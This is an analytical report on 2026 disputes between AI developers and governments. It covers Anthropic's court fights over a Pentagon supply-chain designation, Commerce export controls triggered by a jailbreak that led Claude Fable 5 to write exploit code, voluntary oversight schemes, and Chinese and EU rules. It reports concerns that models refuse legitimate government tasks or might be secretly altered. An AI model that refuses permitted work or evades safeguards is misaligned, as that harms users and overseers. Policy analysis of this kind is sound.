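Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. The California case challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Judge Lin suspended all three on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August and later blocked the measures permanently.

She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

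The evidence of motive came largely from the officials' own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth, in his post, accused the company of arrogance and of trying to strong-arm the military. But the private emails had stayed polite, and no document mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

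The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only when it rejected the clause. This argument has some merit, because Anthropic's public refusal and its rejection of the clause came almost together, and timing alone is not enough to tell which one provoked the punishment. Besides the timing, Lin pointed out that Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for two years while officials praised it, and that the scale of the punishment made little sense unless officials wanted to make an example of the company.

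The technical case for the designation had also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and he repeated the warning in a declaration of 17 March. He dropped it from his next declaration, a week later. Anthropic had explained that a deployed Claude model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the department tests every replacement before using it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version could contain hidden changes, but conceded that this was no more likely with Anthropic's technology than with any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

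That left distrust of the company itself, which Lin held was not enough under § 3252. She read the statute as covering secret acts by an enemy, such as inserting malicious code, rather than a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Officials had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Anthropic also had no chance to correct the technical mistakes before the designation took effect, which violated its right to due process.

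Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers had already offered a much narrower reading of the designation, saying it would not stop a military contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

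### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict than to the financial harm to one company. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

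The department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition so that the court could review both decisions together (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The risks that § 4713 covers include sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction, and acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product, and much depended on the meaning of that last phrase. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to passages that Anthropic quoted in its later petition and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reproduced. On that reading, a supplier's motive does not matter, and training a model to refuse some tasks can count as manipulation.

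Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already declined some tasks from government users, and there had been a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might fail to engage when needed.

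Lin had found little of significance in similar incidents. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's role in the operation when speaking to another vendor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection. These facts are weak evidence that Anthropic would betray the military, and somewhat better evidence that a model can refuse tasks its user considers legitimate. Testing reduces the danger of such refusals, although no test can cover every battlefield situation. The same danger would exist with any other developer's model, as the government admitted in California.

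Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, she wrote, not from an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that dislikes a new term must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The statute's wording partly supports her, because the other acts it lists are mostly hostile or covert, and judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "adversary" in § 3252 but "any person" in § 4713 eight years later, and presumably chose the different wording deliberately.

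This difference in wording explains why the courts could rule against one designation and let the other stand. Mondaq notes that the D.C. judges distinguished Lin's reading of § 3252 rather than rejecting it. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had motivated the punishment, while Katsas found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before being designated, but the D.C. majority thought prompt notice afterwards was sufficient. The majority treated the department's failure to follow the procedure the statute requires beforehand as harmless, since a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

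The courts may disagree partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's lawyers would not defend, and the breadth of these measures was part of her evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which looks more like a purchasing decision. But both cases involved the same events and the same two main officials, Hegseth and Michael, so it is hard to see how both courts could be right about why the department acted.

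The majority's view of harmless error is also troubling. If officials can defend a missing hearing by showing that they had already decided, they have less duty to listen the more firmly they prejudge a case. Lin instead treated the officials' firmness as a sign that their stated reasons were a pretext.

### Can a supplier be both essential and dangerous?

On 24 February Hegseth threatened either to compel Anthropic's cooperation because it was essential to national security or to exclude the company because it was a danger to it. Lin considered the two threats contradictory. Anthropic made a similar point in the D.C. case, pointing out that the department had banned its contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it during a phase-out of up to six months.

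The two threats are easier to reconcile if the danger is that a supplier can refuse. Suppose only one factory makes a part for a missile, and its owner reserves the right to forbid certain launches. A defence ministry could just as sensibly want to override the owner's terms as to stop using the part, because either would end its dependence on the owner's permission. The better the part, the more that dependence would matter. A gradual phase-out would also make sense, because removing the part overnight could do more harm than keeping it for a few months.

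They are much harder to reconcile if the danger is sabotage. Someone who believed that Anthropic might poison its models would not force it to supply them, because a company under compulsion has more reason to do so, and would not keep negotiating a new contract the day after signing the designation. The government's position was therefore weaker under § 3252 than under § 4713 as the D.C. Circuit reads it.

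Even under a broad reading of the statute, the government's statements about the risk are also hard to reconcile. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing, but government lawyers in California said they feared the company might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the department. Either signing would have removed the risk, in which case the risk was the contract term and the concern about hidden changes was irrelevant, or the ultimatum offered Anthropic a way out that did not exist.

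The government's later actions also make it doubtful that the clause was indispensable. By April the department's own National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, and the White House was discussing further cooperation with Anthropic on the model. The agency was later said to be finalising a contract without the clause. This suggests that officials could accept limits when they wanted the model badly enough. It does not prove that the military could have accepted the same terms everywhere, because an intelligence agency looking for software flaws may need fewer freedoms than a combat commander.

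The department's position is coherent only as the modest claim that it did not want to depend on a supplier that restricts its operations. That could justify moving to other suppliers and perhaps excluding Anthropic from weapons systems, but not calling the company an adversary or telling the rest of the government to stop using its products.

### The position in late 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic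 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could apply to any developer whose model refuses requests, but the full court rarely agrees to rehear a case. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the case since the permanent injunction. It is unclear whether the government has since appealed the permanent order. The D.C. Circuit cannot overturn Lin's decision; only the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) or the Supreme Court could.

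Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude again, and companies that sell to the military can do business with Anthropic. The Department of War can still keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to leave those contractors exposed. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs them to in writing, but they may then have to show that they have kept it out of military work.

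It is less clear which Anthropic products the department itself still uses. In March it told its offices to remove them all within 180 days. After Lin's temporary order, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said that the administration was reportedly letting employees and contractors continue using Claude. The department said it had moved most of its AI work elsewhere by June, and it later set a deadline of 30 September for ending all activity involving Anthropic. Little is public about whether it met that deadline or how it treats the National Security Agency's work with Mythos.

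The financial damage has been smaller, or at least less visible, than Anthropic first feared. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its total revenue grew rapidly through the summer. Lin gave that growth little weight because it came after she had suspended the measures. Investors and customers never saw what the full ban would have done, and a smaller developer might not have survived the four weeks before her first order.

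## Who decides whether a powerful model is released?

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model in the United States. Companies decided for themselves whether to release their models until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two models three days after their launch. By September, two leading developers were asking for binding national rules, and the president was refusing to make any.

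### The launch and the order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for letting trusted organisations find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only harmless material.

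Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor, partly because of the Pentagon dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes another quarrel, over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, and they suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. According to The Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

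The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a report that executives at other companies had also warned officials.

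When a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, in July, he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Both accounts could be true, but the order came only a day after the call, so any evaluation was either very quick or relied largely on earlier testing.

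On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had received no earlier sign that the government saw a security threat. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The two accounts conflict less if the only request to pause came that afternoon.

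At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its own offices. The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The order's worldwide effect therefore depended partly on how companies sell online software, since few of them ask customers to prove their nationality.

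### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it trivial, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

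Anthropic's later testing supported this reply. The company reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders with access to those models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers.

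Beyond this one demonstration, the government may have worried that if one method got past the classifiers, another might reach the far stronger hacking abilities behind them. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though it conceded that somebody probably would eventually. The underlying disagreement was about how much risk from undiscovered jailbreaks the public should bear. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that nobody knows how to build those, so requiring them would keep every advanced model off the market.

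The official who spoke to Axios gave a more workable reason for the order, saying the models should stay locked down for some weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. That argument does not depend on Fable 5 having a special flaw, so it would justify delaying any model with similar abilities. But the government had made no such demand of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

### How the models came back

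Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

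He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Reuters saw his letter, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models
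- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more ordinary coding requests. The company promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and to set aside computing capacity for joint research.

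It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale in June, both sides would at least have known which facts to argue about.

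The settlement did not resolve the original disagreement. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weak, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick presented the outcome differently, writing that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

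### What the government had to prove, and what Anthropic could contest

The government did not have to prove anything to anyone outside the executive branch before the order took effect. Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the regulation lets the Commerce Department demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Kessler told the House committee that a letter to a single company does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

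The order was also much broader than the danger the regulation describes. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that he barred every foreigner although the regulation concerns a defined set of countries. A Canadian hospital therefore lost access too. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by the time it shut the models off.

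Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Legal opinion on its chances in court was divided. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because customers only used the models over a network. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful.

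Suing might not have ended the export controls any sooner, since they lasted only 18 days. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which was quick for a federal court. A company loses sales every day it waits for a ruling, while the government loses little, so the company has good reason to accept terms even if it expects to win.

Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane later complained in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the June settlement provides for no notice, hearing or appeal if the department acts again, and no criteria for when it might. The firm had represented Legion against the government, but members of Congress had similar concerns. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what technical evidence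 he had, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again, and Hegseth gave them grounds by using the order to celebrate his own decision to expel the company. But the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model too, and on 26 June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do as well as about who had made them, although it came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received an order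 after its launch.

The GPT-5.6 case may matter more for the future, because the government got a staged release without issuing an order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days is likely to assume that an order could follow if it refuses a request.

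### When developers ask for restraint

In June, two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic again asked for a fair and transparent statutory process on the night it switched off Fable 5.

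Anthropic and the administration both accept that a government may sometimes stop a release, but Anthropic wants a law that specifies when, while the administration prefers to decide case by case. Sacks kept a licensing system out of the June executive order on AI because he thinks licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator. His concern is reasonable, because large companies can more easily afford compliance staff and would help write the tests. But companies can also privately influence case-by-case decisions. The June order followed a call from the head of a company that both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and nobody had to disclose what he said.

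In September, the developers' requests expanded from model release to the pace of development. On the 9th, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman said he agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

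A company may have reason to ask the government to slow it down even though it could slow down by itself. A developer that pauses alone can lose customers and researchers to rivals that do not, and an agreement among rivals to pause together could break antitrust law. A statute would solve both problems. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model shows that a company can make some sacrifice alone, but the delay did not bind other developers. A sceptic may fairly object that a company certain it was building something catastrophic would stop whatever its rivals did. But Amodei claims only a serious risk, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear leaving the lead to less careful companies.

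The administration's main reply is that it would be unwise for America to back away while other countries develop the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made this argument when he rejected a pause in an interview with CNBC on 30 September. He added that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws are much less suited to a large cyberattack than to a faulty product that injures its buyer, because they mostly work after the damage is done, and a cyberattack could do more damage than any company can pay for.

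Controls on release would do little to slow AI development. While Fable 5 was off the market, Anthropic's American staff could still use it to help build its successor. A government that wanted to slow development would have to regulate training and internal use. The June order affected these only by barring foreign researchers from using the model for two weeks.

### The voluntary arrangements

Trump's executive order of 2 June created the voluntary scheme for early government access to models. It gave officials 60 days to design a classified testing process for deciding which models the scheme covers. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

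Testing a model before launch does not by itself prevent a clash over its release. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes in its criticism of the June directive that American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. The testers had no authority to approve the model, and nobody had agreed in advance what result would stop a launch. Anthropic could therefore treat the review as a reason to go ahead, and the Commerce Department could act three days later as if the review had not settled whether the model should be released.

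The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump and the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the accord appears to have no legal force and that Trump has described it as self-regulation.

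On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton in charge, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its three other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to examine the dangers, review existing law and recommend what the government should do.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the Force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December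 it met executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set deadlines for safety work under the accord, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

Officials can question a company that misses a deadline under a voluntary accord, but the company has broken no law. The executive order binds federal officials, not developers. When Trump announced the Force, he did not say it had any power to enforce the accord.

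Officials have other ways to apply pressure. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, sits on the Force, and his agency can already act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that advertised an outside review and then skipped it might face such a case. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could bring claims if it misled them about its safeguards. Both risks depend on what a company says about itself, so a company can reduce them by keeping its promises vague.

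Anthropic's commitments of 30 June carry the clearest penalty, because the Commerce Department has said it will consider new export controls if the company breaks them. No other developer is known to have accepted similar terms. In practice, the strongest sanction behind the voluntary system is the power to impose export controls, which no court has tested for this purpose.

### Will Congress write the rules?

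Several proposals would replace these arrangements with a statute. An article in War on the Rocks, a journal of defence and foreign policy, recommends a review agency in which the government carries the burden of proof. A restriction would require an independently validated finding and a written decision. It would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and courts could review it. Under such rules, Lutnick would have had to show in June that the Amazon technique gave attackers something they could not get from other models. But if a jailbreak did give attackers a powerful cyberweapon, even a week of validation could be too long, so a workable law would probably need to allow short emergency orders that expired unless the agency confirmed them.

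Democratic gains in November have improved the prospects for safety legislation, and members of both parties questioned the June order. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Supporters could try to attach safety rules to a bill he needs, such as a budget, though this approach usually favours narrow provisions over a new agency.

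A narrower change may be easier to pass. In January 2026 the House approved the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled American technology over a network. If it became law, it would remove much of the legal doubt about orders like the one in June. Developers would lose their best argument in court, and they would still get no hearing unless Congress added the protections that Amodei and others have asked for.

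## How do China, Europe and other states deal with AI developers?

The US government could get Fable 5 taken off the market in one evening because Anthropic is an American company. China has similar power over Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most other states depend on models from one of those two countries, and deal with the developers as customers and as regulators of their own markets. In 2026, Australia also dealt with them as the victim of a break-in.

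### How China controls its developers

Under rules from 2023, a Chinese company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a chatbot that could sway public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. These rules are mostly about content, and they exempt systems that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without filing.

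The Communist Party also organises its members inside companies. Chinese law requires firms to accommodate party activity, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. Outsiders can rarely tell how much these branches and committees influence business decisions.

Small shareholdings give officials a more definite role. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Another reportedly took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Officials seem to have wanted these "golden shares" mainly to supervise news and video, so the shares are weaker evidence of control over AI research.

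Since early 2026, Chinese officials have required leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Chinese state companies have long held their executives' passports, but The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the new restrictions depend on how important a person's work is to the country. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The same month, China introduced exit bans for anyone it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). These rules make it harder for American laboratories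 to hire Chinese researchers, but they may also persuade ambitious engineers to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". It lists state purchasing, technical standards and the allocation of compute among the government's instruments, and argues that a government with so many of them has little need to seize a company. It suggests Beijing might go further if, for example, a laboratory became indispensable while resisting official guidance, or moved its computing offshore. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and require government access before resorting to expropriation.

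### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, tried to get out of China's reach. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by an American venture firm, closed its Chinese offices in July and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

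The commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. In March, regulators summoned two of the founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale. It claimed authority over a Singaporean company because the technology came from China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that Chinese regulators treat intellectual property developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset, wherever the parent company is registered.

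Many observers doubted that the order could work, because Manus staff had already moved into Meta's offices and Meta had built the technology into its products. A person briefed on the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit with Trump (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). But on 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Meta had never conceded that the purchase was unlawful, but it had reasons to comply. It earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and two of the people who had joined it through the purchase could not leave China.

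The government also investigated several other start-ups that had moved abroad. It reportedly began requiring approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

### Does the state fully control them?

The Manus case is good evidence that Beijing can reverse a deal it dislikes. But Manus, a promising AI company, had already shut its offices, moved its technology abroad and sold itself before the state acted. If officials had fully controlled the company, they would have stopped it from leaving in July 2025.

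China's government appears to do some bargaining with AI developers over the rules on foreign sales. In summer 2026 the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the limits could have covered models with openly published weights. That would have hurt the companies badly, because publishing weights is how they won users abroad while they were still about seven months behind American developers, by the estimate in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

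The draft that the ministry published on 16 October was much milder. It would forbid the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 more, according to the law firm article Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The forbidden group includes tools that generate malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. A licence would be necessary to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any one of three tests, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists:

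- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights)
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain capabilities.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to fall under China's proposed AI export controls, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But foreigners could still use such models through an app or over a network, and the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences once the company registered them, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report by the state media outlet Global Times.

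It is unclear whether the companies won these exemptions by arguing for them, because the ministry has its own reasons to want the world to use Chinese models. The draft spares most of the business that the summer proposals threatened. Still, when a company must register an export, officials get notice of it and a chance to object. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, but the exemptions depend on the final rules. The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

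The interests of Chinese developers and their government differ most clearly over chips. Developers want the best available, usually Nvidia's, while the government wants customers for Chinese chipmakers. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Trump has said that Beijing broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 for this reason. Officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, according to press reports in August 2025. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

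In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China was reportedly examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude. The suspicion is so far unconfirmed, but if it is correct, two of China's best-known developers were sending data to an American competitor, and the regulator found out only afterwards.

Chinese developers' military work is harder to judge. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the defence industry, although a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. No Chinese developer is known to have refused the military as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but one that did would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

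The Chinese government can stop almost any particular sale, trip or release once it knows about it. This gives it much more power over AI companies than the US government has, but not enough to direct their daily work.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has few developers near the frontier. The best known is Mistral, in which France's state investment bank holds a small stake. The EU's power over AI developers comes mainly from its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

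The duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the dangers, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

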